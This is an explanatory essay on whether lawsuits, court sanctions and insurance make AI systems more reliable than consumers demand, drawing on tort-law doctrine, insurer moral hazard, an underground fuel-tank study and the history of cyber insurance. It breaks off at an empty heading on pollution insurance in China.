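# Do Lawsuits, Court Sanctions and Insurers Make AI More Reliable Than Consumers Demand?

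## How the cost of an error determines how much reliability is bought

AI liability is the law courts use to decide who pays when an artificial intelligence system gives a wrong answer or causes harm. American judges worked out the main rules in disputes over barges, cars and lawn mowers, and are now applying them to chatbots. The pressure on a company can take several forms. A judge may fine a lawyer for filing a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a court decision or quotation invented by an AI system. An injured person may sue for damages. An insurer that expects to pay for such claims may charge more or decline to cover them.

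Buyers put up with mistakes in a tool that is cheap and mostly right. Whether lawsuits, sanctions and insurers make anyone pay for more reliability than buyers demand depends first on how much a mistake costs the firm that could have prevented it. Some of that cost falls on the developer, which builds the AI model, and some on the deployer, the business or professional that uses the model to serve others.

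### When a firm stops paying for accuracy

Harvard's teaching essay *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* uses the example of a chimney to show that each added precaution should be judged by its own cost and benefit, not those of the whole package. There is a 1% chance that a spark will set a roof alight and do $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $100. A coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and cuts the expected loss to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. The two coats together cost $60 and remove $100 of expected loss, but the second costs $20 more than it saves.

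Accuracy in an AI system works the same way. Suppose that a deployer's system produces N outputs a year and that a share e of them, the error rate, is wrong. Each error costs the deployer h in staff time, refunds and lost goodwill. An error also has a chance q of ending in a legal loss of average size L, lawyers' fees included. The fees matter: Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the legal system consumes a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Halving the error rate prevents N(e/2) errors. If the halving costs k a year, the deployer should pay for it only if

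N(e/2)(h + qL) > k

A hypothetical firm produces 10,000 outputs a year, and 1% of them contain errors. Each error costs the firm $20, and each halving of the error rate costs $20,000. Without liability, the first halving prevents 50 errors and saves only $1,000, so the firm does not buy it. If 1% of errors lead to a legal loss of $50,000, the expected cost of each error rises by $500 to $520. The first halving then saves $26,000, and the firm buys it. The second would prevent only 25 more errors and save $13,000, so the firm does not buy it.

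| Halvings bought | Errors a year | Spending on accuracy | Total yearly cost without liability | Total yearly cost with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $0 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| One | 50 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $46,000 |
| Two | 25 | $40,000 | $40,500 | $53,000 |

Liability has moved the stopping point, but 50 errors a year remain. In this example, the expected legal cost per error must exceed $380 for the first halving to pay for itself, $780 for the second and $1,580 for the third, so each further halving needs roughly twice the legal pressure. These figures hold k at $20,000, but later improvements to a system usually cost more than early ones, which would raise the later thresholds further. N also matters, because an improvement to the model itself serves every deployer at once. A given cost per error therefore justifies far more spending by the developer than by any single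 deployer, provided that the cost reaches the developer.

Shavell points out that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller enough reason to make it safe even without liability. Liability becomes useful when customers misjudge the risk or when the person harmed isn't a customer. For example, a homeowner will spend $80 on a device that removes a $100 fire risk to their own roof, but without liability they have no financial reason to buy it if the risk is to a neighbor's roof.

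Lawsuits often make injurers pay for only part of the harm they cause. In the Harvard essay, a factory's pollution costs 100 residents $10 each, and a $750 filter would prevent it. If only 60 residents can afford to sue, the factory expects to pay $600 and doesn't buy the filter. Shavell sets out the textbook remedy, which is to raise damages to offset the injurer's chance of escaping them. A firm can also respond to liability by lowering N, either by taking the AI system off riskier work or by using it less, without improving the system.

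### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. California jurors must decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation, according to an instruction quoted in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Economists use a more precise test from a 1947 case about runaway barges, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity. This is close to the stopping rule above, but it uses the harm to other people instead of the firm's legal bill. In practice, courts also generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal-affairs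 publication.

Strict liability makes a defendant responsible for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. In the basic model, it produces no more care than negligence does. Suppose that in the invented example every person harmed by an error sues, and the firm's legal losses equal the harm. Under negligence, a court would find the firm at fault for skipping the first halving of errors, which costs $20,000 and spares other people $25,000 of expected harm, but not for skipping the second. The firm therefore buys one halving and owes nothing for the remaining 50 errors. Under strict liability it also buys one halving, because the second costs more than it saves, but it pays about $25,000 a year in damages for the remaining errors.

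The two rules have different effects on how much the firm uses the system. Under negligence, a careful firm can expand its use without paying for the extra harm, so Shavell concludes that it will do too much of the activity. Negligence also requires a court to decide how much care was enough, and firms that cannot predict that decision may overspend on care to avoid liability.

Product liability makes sellers answer for injuries caused by defective products. For most physical goods, the simplest case is a single faulty item, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. Complaints about an AI system more often concern its design, for which courts have two tests. The case usually quoted for both is the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), brought by a worker hit by falling lumber as he jumped from a high-lift loader. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design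 is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, also called risk-utility, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers.

The choice between the two tests matters when buyers tolerate errors. If everybody knows that chatbots make things up, a chatbot that does so may be no more dangerous than its users expect. The California court rejected that reasoning for manufacturers, refusing to let the "low esteem" in which the public held a dangerous product reduce its maker's responsibility. It gave the example of a power mower with an unguarded hole, which a jury could find defective even though any buyer could see the hole. The state's current jury guidance, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), likewise allows a product that satisfies consumers' expectations to be found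 defective because its danger was too easily preventable. A design whose benefits outweigh its risks can also be defective if it disappoints consumers' expectations.

Not all states follow California. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, counts about half the states as having eliminated or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility. Masterman and Viscusi call the consumer-expectations test ill-suited to complex products and impossible to apply predictably. The risk-utility test follows the logic of the second coat of paint. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the "optimal" precautions that product liability should induce as those cost-justified by the damages they avert. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, favours the consumer-expectations test for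 AI, but argues that consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of risk. On that reading, a clear notice that a system makes mistakes could lower q while leaving e unchanged.

Two legal limits keep q low for many everyday errors. First, Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, because courts have not settled whether software is a product. Second, negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A user who breaks a leg because of a wrong answer can have a claim against someone they had no prior relationship with, but a user who only loses money will often need a contract, or a professional such as a lawyer or an accountant who owed them a duty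 of care.

### How insurance changes the calculation

A firm that fears legal losses can pay an insurer a premium to cover them. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy. Before selling a policy, the insurer underwrites it, which means assessing the risk and deciding whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price.

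Insurance can preserve or remove the incentive that liability gives a firm to prevent errors, depending on how the premium is set. Ignoring overheads, an insurer that can measure the invented firm's error rate would charge it $50,000 a year at 100 errors and $25,000 at 50. The first halving of errors would still save the firm $26,000, including $1,000 of its own costs, so the firm would still buy it. If the insurer cannot tell accurate systems from inaccurate ones and charges the same for both, the halving saves the firm only that $1,000, as it would without liability. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss is called moral hazard.

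A deductible restores part of the incentive. With a deductible of $10,000 on each $50,000 loss, the halving is worth $6,000 to the firm, far less than its price. The firm would buy it only if the deductible exceeded $38,000. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other tools insurers have, including monitoring the policyholder, requiring safety practices as a condition of cover and refusing to pay when the policyholder breaks the terms. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and says it is disputed how often insurers use such tools well enough to outweigh moral hazard.

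Three kinds of business policy matter most for AI. General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers a client's financial loss from faulty work, and a technology version covers losses from faulty software and technical services. Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks. Insurers wrote few of these policies with AI in mind, but EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that existing general liability and cyber policies cover many AI risks. Some insurers have responded by adding AI exclusions, and others have begun to sell policies for AI alone.

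### Ordinary errors, sought-out failures and tail risk

The stopping rule counts errors on the requests a system ordinarily receives, such as when a shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy or a research tool misreads a judgment. These errors are frequent and mostly small, and a firm can estimate e by checking a sample of outputs. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) identify their main source as capabilities failure, meaning that the system is not good enough for the job, and expect it to become rarer as AI improves. They separately treat harms from misaligned systems, which can do the task but have goals that conflict with the user's, and from misuse, in which a user instructs the system to do damage.

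Misuse often depends on failures that an adversary seeks out. The error rate is a poor guide to this risk because the adversary's requests are not a random sample. If a safeguard fails on one phrasing in a thousand, an ordinary user will probably never see it fail. Someone who tries a thousand different phrasings has about a 63% chance of getting through, assuming each attempt is independent. If the failure rate were halved, they would need only two thousand attempts for the same chance. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes their task easier than this calculation suggests.

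Deliberate harm is also hard to insure. The regulators' association NAIC, in its *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, defines an accident as an unexpected event "without deliberate intent", and Trout notes that people cannot buy insurance for harm they mean to do. But a developer does not intend the harm when a stranger abuses its model, so this limit does not apply to the developer's liability for its own carelessness.

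Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely event with very large losses. Trout sets the threshold for catastrophic accidents at $100 million. In principle, the stopping rule applies to them as it does to other accidents. A one in 100,000 chance each year of a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, so halving that chance is worth $50,000 a year. But no firm can estimate a probability that small from its own records, and a firm with only $5 million to lose would put its expected cost at $50 a year.

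A tail event can happen without an adversary. In one of Trout's examples, an AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform and brings down systems that depend on it. Some adversaries only want a discount from a shop's chatbot, which is no catastrophe. Catastrophic misuse is a tail event with an adversary, someone who deliberately uses an AI system to cause mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

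### Three views of the pressure

One view is that liability and insurance raise reliability because legal losses and premiums rise with the error rate, so firms buy accuracy that their customers alone would not have paid for. A second view is that they only move the cost, because contracts, flat premiums and exclusions pass the legal loss to somebody with no control over the error rate, and the errors continue. A third view is that catastrophic risk needs its own liability rules. On this view, existing law may work for everyday mistakes but leaves the developer with too little of a very large loss, so developers will be pressed to prevent catastrophes only if legislators or courts change the law.

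## The view that liability and insurance raise reliability

Moral hazard is the usual economic objection to relying on insurance for safety. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can instead make their customers more careful. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they write that insurers can reduce moral hazard and sometimes eliminate it. An insurer loses money on every accident it covers, so it has a reason to make its customers safer. It has usually seen far more accidents than they have, so it has some idea of how to do this. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance.

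Some of the people who now apply the idea to AI have a commercial interest in it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI to electricity and cars, which they say insurers helped make safe. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Trout consults for it. AIUC insures and certifies AI agents, which are systems that make decisions and act without constant human oversight. Kvist expects such insurance to become a big business, according to Fortune (2025).

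Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a similar case in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), calling insurance "one of the most effective safety regulators the United States has". Allen recommends licensing bodies to verify AI systems, an idea developed by the paper's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom. Riedenstein, the author of *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025), writes from a policy institute that doesn't sell insurance. Researchers have long asked AI companies for outside testing and risk assessments, with little success, and Riedenstein thinks the companies may listen to insurers.

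### From a lawsuit to a premium

Damages make firms pay for errors that injure people, but a firm that might be sued knows only that it may one day owe a large sum. Insurance replaces that possibility with a premium due this year. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the premium to a Pigouvian tax, which charges an activity for the harm it does to others. If the premium follows the risk, a manager can weigh the cost of a precaution against the saving at the next renewal, without having to predict a trial. Unlike a government agency that sets a tax at the wrong level, an insurer that misjudges the risk loses money.

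Insurers also turn vague legal duties into instructions. A firm may not learn what reasonable care required until a court rules against it, but an insurer can specify precautions in advance. Insurers can simplify the question of fault too. For example, motor insurers' claims staff generally presume that a driver who runs into the car in front is at fault.

Competition gives insurers a reason to look for cheap precautions. Suppose a precaution costs a customer $100 and prevents $300 of expected claims. An insurer that requires it can take $300 off the premium, which leaves the customer $200 better off than with a rival that doesn't. Once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer also keeps what it saves by helping to prevent further losses.

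### How insurers limit moral hazard

Besides setting deductibles, insurers try to match each premium to the customer's risk. They ask for detailed applications, survey sites and adjust a customer's premium after claims. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. Product liability insurers ask how a manufacturer designs, inspects and labels its goods. Insurers also pool claims data through industry bureaus, which helps small insurers that have few claims of their own to learn from.

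An insurer can make cover conditional on specific safeguards, or refuse it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, underwriters look for "good risk", meaning customers who will be profitable to insure, so they must study an applicant's culture and risk management as well as its past losses.

Checking every answer on every insurance application would be expensive. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method, in which the insurer accepts most answers as true and investigates only the customers who later make a claim. If a customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. A law firm that falsely told its insurer that staff checked every AI-generated citation could lose its cover when it made a claim. The threat encourages honest answers, but it also gives insurers a reason to ask vague questions that they can later use against a policyholder.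 Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge this risk and rely on courts to punish insurers that do so.

Some precautions mostly benefit people who haven't paid for them. Lojack is a transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Because it is hidden, it also deters thieves from stealing cars that don't have one. Car owners therefore buy fewer than would be best for everyone. An insurer that covers many cars gains from the general fall in theft, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often gave a 20% discount to owners who installed one. An insurer covering many deployers of the same AI model would likewise gain from a test that found a fault affecting all of them.

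None of this guarantees fewer accidents overall. Trout models the result as a balance between the carelessness that insurance encourages and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. In that model, insurance can help only where something was already distorting firms' decisions about care, such as having too little money to pay for the harm they might cause.

### How one insurer's conditions become a standard

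Insurers' conditions reach more firms when customers insist on insurance. CSIS points out that businesses routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant cover. Allen's most dramatic example is the 2012 campaign against Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, Iran's exports fell sharply. The episode shows that demanding proof of cover can stop an activity, but it is not evidence that insured tankers had fewer spills.

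Trout and colleagues see the same pressure starting to affect AI companies. They write that "in order to win enterprise contracts, vendors need insurance", and that vendors must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Their evidence comes from copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe were making similar promises. Smaller vendors bought insurance to make their own promises credible. Customer demand evidently spread the protection, but Trout and colleagues give no figures on whether the tools then copied less protected work.

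Supporters of the view do not claim that the whole chain already works for AI. Allen writes that insurers mostly cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist, and that many are securing the right to exclude AI from standard policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report led by AIUC, warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability. Supporters therefore argue largely from what insurers did with older technologies.

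### Fire codes and crash tests

Fire insurance is the oldest example. The mutual insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 encouraged people in Philadelphia, a city of closely packed wooden houses, to build in brick. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it is still one of the main organizations that write American fire codes. These codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Almost all governments do, and Allen attributes this to insurers grading how strictly each community enforces its code and setting prices accordingly.

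This history is good evidence that insurers can write detailed safety rules that builders and governments accept. It is weaker evidence of how many fires insurers prevented, because governments made the rules compulsory and building materials and firefighting changed over the same period. Neither Allen nor Trout and colleagues compare insured places with similar uninsured ones. Fire is also an easier case than AI liability, because homeowners don't want to die in a fire, whatever their policy pays. Trout notes that moral hazard is typically greater when a policy pays for harm to other people, since the policyholder lacks that personal reason to be careful.

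American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It crash-tests cars, publishes ratings and has lobbied for airbags. Ben-Shahar and Logue say its ratings are often stricter than those of the federal road safety agency, with more attention to matters such as roof strength. Trout and colleagues say its work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. That figure includes nearly six decades before the institute existed, and it does not separate the insurers' contribution from that of regulators, better roads or better medicine. In a longer paper, Trout calls such cooperation among insurers the exception.

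Crash ratings also work partly by raising consumer demand for safety, which is a different route from liability. Buyers can see which cars are safer, and manufacturers improve their designs to win those buyers. Published tests of AI systems might do the same, but that would not show that legal losses had pushed reliability beyond what informed consumers wanted.

Workplace insurance is a closer parallel to AI liability insurance, because employers pay premiums to cover injuries to other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that basing those premiums on each employer's accident record made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

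### The study of underground fuel tanks

The most detailed test concerns leaks at petrol stations. In the late 1980s new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay to clean up a leak. They could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per incident or join a state fund offering comparable cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund, financed mainly by fuel taxes, that charged every owner the same small fee regardless of how likely their tanks were to leak.

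By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used this difference in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* to measure what happens when the price of cover starts to depend on risk.

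In a summary for the Cato Institute, Yin and colleagues report that one insurer charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old. An earlier leak added 10–20%. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, and doing the work early cost roughly $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would have paid the $2,700 and saved nothing.

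| State | How owners were covered after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund with a flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund with a flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, as one would expect while federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, Yin and colleagues estimated the saving at around $400 million.

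About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, where owners took more old tanks out of service than owners in the other two states did. The rest came from closures. The sites that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak, although Michigan did not lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois. The AI equivalent would be firms withdrawing their least reliable systems as well as improving the others.

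The design addresses several rival explanations. Every owner needed some form of cover, so careful owners could not have chosen private insurance while careless ones chose the fund. Owners facing higher premiums might have hidden leaks, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors tested the ground whenever a site closed. Yin and colleagues think concealment is unlikely, though they cannot rule it out.

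A harder problem is that only one state changed its system, so something else particular to Michigan could account for part of the difference. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve as the old tanks disappeared. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

The study is good evidence that insurance priced by risk leads to fewer accidents than insurance at a flat price. But owners in all three states were insured, so it cannot show that insurance does better than leaving firms to face lawsuits uninsured, a claim that supporters of regulation by insurance sometimes need. On that point, Trout cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when firms could not otherwise pay for the damage they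 cause.

Tank insurers had another advantage because a tank's age and construction are easy to check and predict leaks well. An AI insurer would need a measure of the AI system that is just as easy to check and predicts future claims just as well.

### Why reliability could exceed consumer demand

An AI system's errors often harm somebody other than the customer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, says that it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 because Google's AI search summaries wrongly reported that a state attorney general was suing it. It sued Google for $110 million, as Riedenstein recounts. A person who read the summary could choose another installer and might never learn of the mistake. Google's users therefore had little reason to demand more accurate summaries, but a successful lawsuit would give Google a reason to improve them.

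Even customers injured by a product may not bear the full cost of choosing it. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that health insurers rarely charge people more for buying dangerous products, so other policyholders cover much of an injured buyer's medical bill. The manufacturer's liability insurer, by contrast, can examine the product and charge for the risk.

Scale also gives a company a reason to prevent errors that almost none of its users notice. Suppose that a model makes a harmful mistake on one request in 100,000. Someone who makes 1,000 requests a year has about a 1% chance of encountering it and will probably never think about it. A company that answers 100 million requests a year will produce the mistake about 1,000 times. If each occurrence adds $500 in expected legal costs, the company has a reason to spend up to $500,000 a year on preventing it. An insurer that covers several such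 companies can detect even rarer failures.

Trout expects the effect to be much smaller where the victim is the customer, because a firm that harms its own customers already loses business. An insurer may still help in those cases by certifying a product's quality, since buyers know the insurer will have to pay if its assessment is wrong. Trout thinks insurance can do more where the victim is outside the transaction, and most of all for large, rare accidents. On this account, insurance would do least to reduce the ordinary mistakes that users see for themselves.

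The law also limits how much care insurers will demand. Under negligence, an insurer pays damages only if its policyholder took too little care, so Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to offer discounts for care well above the legal standard. Property insurers can demand more than the building code requires because they pay for a fire even when the owner was not at fault. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that liability insurers' ability to inspect products strengthens the case for strict liability, which removes that limit by making policyholders liable regardless of fault. Where the law gives the victim no claim, as is often true when a stranger's careless mistake costs someone only money, a liability insurer pays no damages and so has no reason to ask for fewer errors.

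## The view that liability and insurance move the cost without reducing the errors

Even where the law makes a firm pay for its errors, the firm's insurer may find it cheaper to tolerate the errors than to prevent them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) make the main case for this view in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*. They accept that insurers will help AI companies absorb the cost of lawsuits, but do not expect this to make the companies' systems much safer. Schwarcz studies insurance law and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy, and they base their prediction on the insurance that companies buy against hacking.

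Schwarcz had made a more general case in 2022 with the law professor Kenneth Abraham. They argued that an insurer that curbs moral hazard is mostly limiting damage that insurance would have caused. In their view, an insurer counts as a safety regulator only if it brings losses below what firms would have had without insurance, which they thought insurers rarely do. Trout cites their article for examples of insurers that failed to cooperate, set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

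### How an insurer can profit without rewarding safety

An insurer can cover its total claims without matching each customer's premium to that customer's risk. Suppose two deployers are the same size and each error carries an expected legal cost of $500, as in the earlier invented example. One makes 150 errors a year and the other makes 50, so their expected claims are $75,000 and $25,000. If the insurer charges each of them $50,000, it breaks even. The careful firm pays twice its expected claims, and the careless firm would save nothing on its premium by halving its errors.

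A rival insurer could offer the careful firm a better price, but it would first have to find out which firm was careful. An inspection that cost more than $25,000 would exceed the rival's potential gain. Schwarcz and Wolff expect inspections of AI systems to be expensive because most insurers don't employ the technical experts needed to do them. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that brokers and customers will press insurers to keep assessments light, as they have in cyber insurance.

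The fuel-tank study by Yin and colleagues also supports this part of the critics' case, because owners who paid a flat fee retired fewer old tanks.

Research into prevention is also easy to copy. An insurer might spend heavily to discover that one check on an AI system's answers halves the number of claims. Once it put that check on its application form, competitors could demand the same check without paying for the research. Insurers can avoid this problem by sharing the cost. Trout notes that the car insurers who funded crash-test research represented 80% of the market, so they could expect to keep much of the benefit. Cost-sharing is harder to organise for AI because its risks fall under several kinds of policy, and Schwarcz and Wolff think this will give insurers fewer chances to build up expertise in any one of them.

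A liability insurer can also cut its costs by making claims harder to win. After a cyberattack, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because a written account could help somebody prove negligence. The company is then less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less likely to learn how to prevent the next attack. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) accepts this criticism while defending insurance as a way to govern AI. Schwarcz and Wolff add that the practice damages insurers' own records, which don't always show what safeguards a company had when an attack succeeded. An AI company might likewise adopt safeguards that look good in court but prevent few errors.

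Trout's answer is to make liability clearer, so that lawyers have less to argue about. Once the law clearly made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed greatly in those years, and Trout doesn't separate the insurers' contribution from the effects of those changes.

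Some of the cost may also fall on the people liability is supposed to protect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld points out that a company's liability insurer often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Companies pass the cost of liability on through higher prices, so consumers pay twice to insure against the same injury. Geistfeld argues that a broad form of strict liability could therefore leave consumers worse off even if it reduced accidents, because the extra insurance might cost them more than the added safety was worth.

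### Cyber insurance from 2002 to 2022

In 2002 a breach at a California state data centre exposed information about thousands of state employees. Partly in response, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of residents' personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data began to sue. In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, estimated that the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

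Insurers began to sell cover for these bills, starting with breaches of personal data because the new reporting laws gave them at least some figures to work from. Companies did not have to report most other attacks and usually did not disclose them, because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

By October 2012 the federal government wanted the cyber insurance market to grow faster, and the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss what was holding it back. Officials hoped that insurance would encourage companies to protect their computers, much as fire insurance encourages people to install sprinklers. Insurers would learn from past claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to customers who adopted them. They could also revise their requirements at each annual renewal, while a government agency might take years to pass a regulation.

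The market did grow, but insurers never learned to price security well. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. It could also say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, and forget that some old accounts still needed only a password. Because insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security could expect to pay the same premium as before.

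In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge in claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Few insurers had expected this, and they doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Earlier claims had predicted later ones poorly because attackers kept changing their methods in response to new defences.

Insurers were also finding that they might have to pay for cyberattacks under policies never meant to cover them. In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's of London required its insurers to state explicitly whether their policies covered such attacks. According to the trade publication Insurance Insider, the industry took several years to revise its property, marine, casualty and financial policies. The new wording helped settle who would pay for an attack but did not directly prevent attacks.

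In 2022 President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected reporting to begin in 2026. They argued that it could have started 20 years earlier if officials hadn't relied on insurers to collect the data.

This history is strong evidence that a liability insurance market can grow for two decades without insurers learning to reward precautions, but weaker evidence that insurance did nothing for security. Criminals became more capable over the same period, so losses could have risen even if insured companies were better protected than they would have been without insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff do not compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

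### What carries over to AI

AI insurers have the same shortage of data. Companies don't have to report most AI failures, so the public record consists mainly of failures that were too visible to hide or that ended in court. Some losses may never be traced to AI. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victim's insurer will probably see an ordinary cyberattack. AI systems also change quickly, so last year's claims may involve a product nobody uses any more. Because many deployers rely on the same few models, one fault can produce claims from many customers at once.

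Insurers also don't know which precautions to demand. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. To judge whether requiring access controls would prevent breaches, an insurer would also need to know how many of the companies without a breach lacked them. If nearly all did, the 97% figure would be little evidence that the controls work.

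The comparison is less convincing for ordinary errors. Cyber incidents almost always involve an attacker who adapts to the victim's defences. No such attacker is involved when a chatbot misquotes a refund policy, and a sample of its answers will show how often it makes that mistake. Trout adds that testing a live AI system is cheap compared with testing a nuclear reactor, whose risks insurers also had to price with almost no history of losses.

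Schwarcz and Wolff accept part of this. They expect insurers to predict crashes of self-driving cars reasonably well, because crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to study. For years, a few insurers have also guaranteed an AI system's performance on narrow tasks. But Schwarcz and Wolff think the technology is changing too fast for this to work outside areas where companies have already used AI for some time.

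Even when the error rate is easy to measure, an insurer also needs to know how often people will sue and how much they will win. A sample of 1,000 answers may give a good estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't measure either of these. Until courts have decided more cases, an insurer may know that one system makes half as many errors as another without knowing whether the difference is worth $500 or $50,000 a year. Insurers also won't always have an error rate they can trust. In 2026 the trade commentary *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* said that insurers were pricing uncertainty instead of risk because models lacked independent evaluation.

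### Whether insurers spread better security

Defenders of insurance often cite multi-factor authentication as a success. Riedenstein writes that it became standard because insurers in the 2010s were nervous about cyber risk, but gives no evidence that insurers caused the change. Trout claims more specifically that cyber insurers have agreed to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches individual devices for signs of an attack.

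Trout also says that insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host them. Scanning would answer much of the complaint about questionnaires, since it might find the old account that a customer had forgotten. But it had evidently not replaced questionnaires everywhere, because Schwarcz and Wolff wrote only a few months earlier that many insurers still relied on them.

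A requirement on an application form is good evidence of what insurers asked for, but weak evidence that more companies used the protection, and even weaker evidence that they suffered fewer attacks. Companies might have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway, because software suppliers were promoting it or because they had seen competitors attacked. A proper test would follow similar companies whose insurers introduced the requirement at different times, or compare them with uninsured companies. Neither Trout nor Riedenstein cites such a test.

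Trout has another reply, which doesn't require insurers to measure anyone's precautions. Even a crude premium usually rises with the size of a company or the scale on which it uses AI, so it discourages companies from taking on more risk. If insurance adds $5 to the cost of each answer from a deployer's system, the deployer will stop using the system for tasks where the value of an answer exceeds its production cost by less than $5. The system then makes fewer errors in total, although its error rate on the remaining tasks may not change.

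That reduces harm, but it doesn't make the AI more reliable, and it discourages careful and careless companies equally. The effect also weakens if the insurer charges by revenue instead of use, because a company can greatly increase the number of answers its chatbot gives without increasing its sales. Trout cites the profitability of cyber insurance as a sign that a company's size and industry predict losses well enough overall. The critics can accept this, since their complaint is that insurers make money this way without rewarding safer customers.

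### Pollution insurance in China

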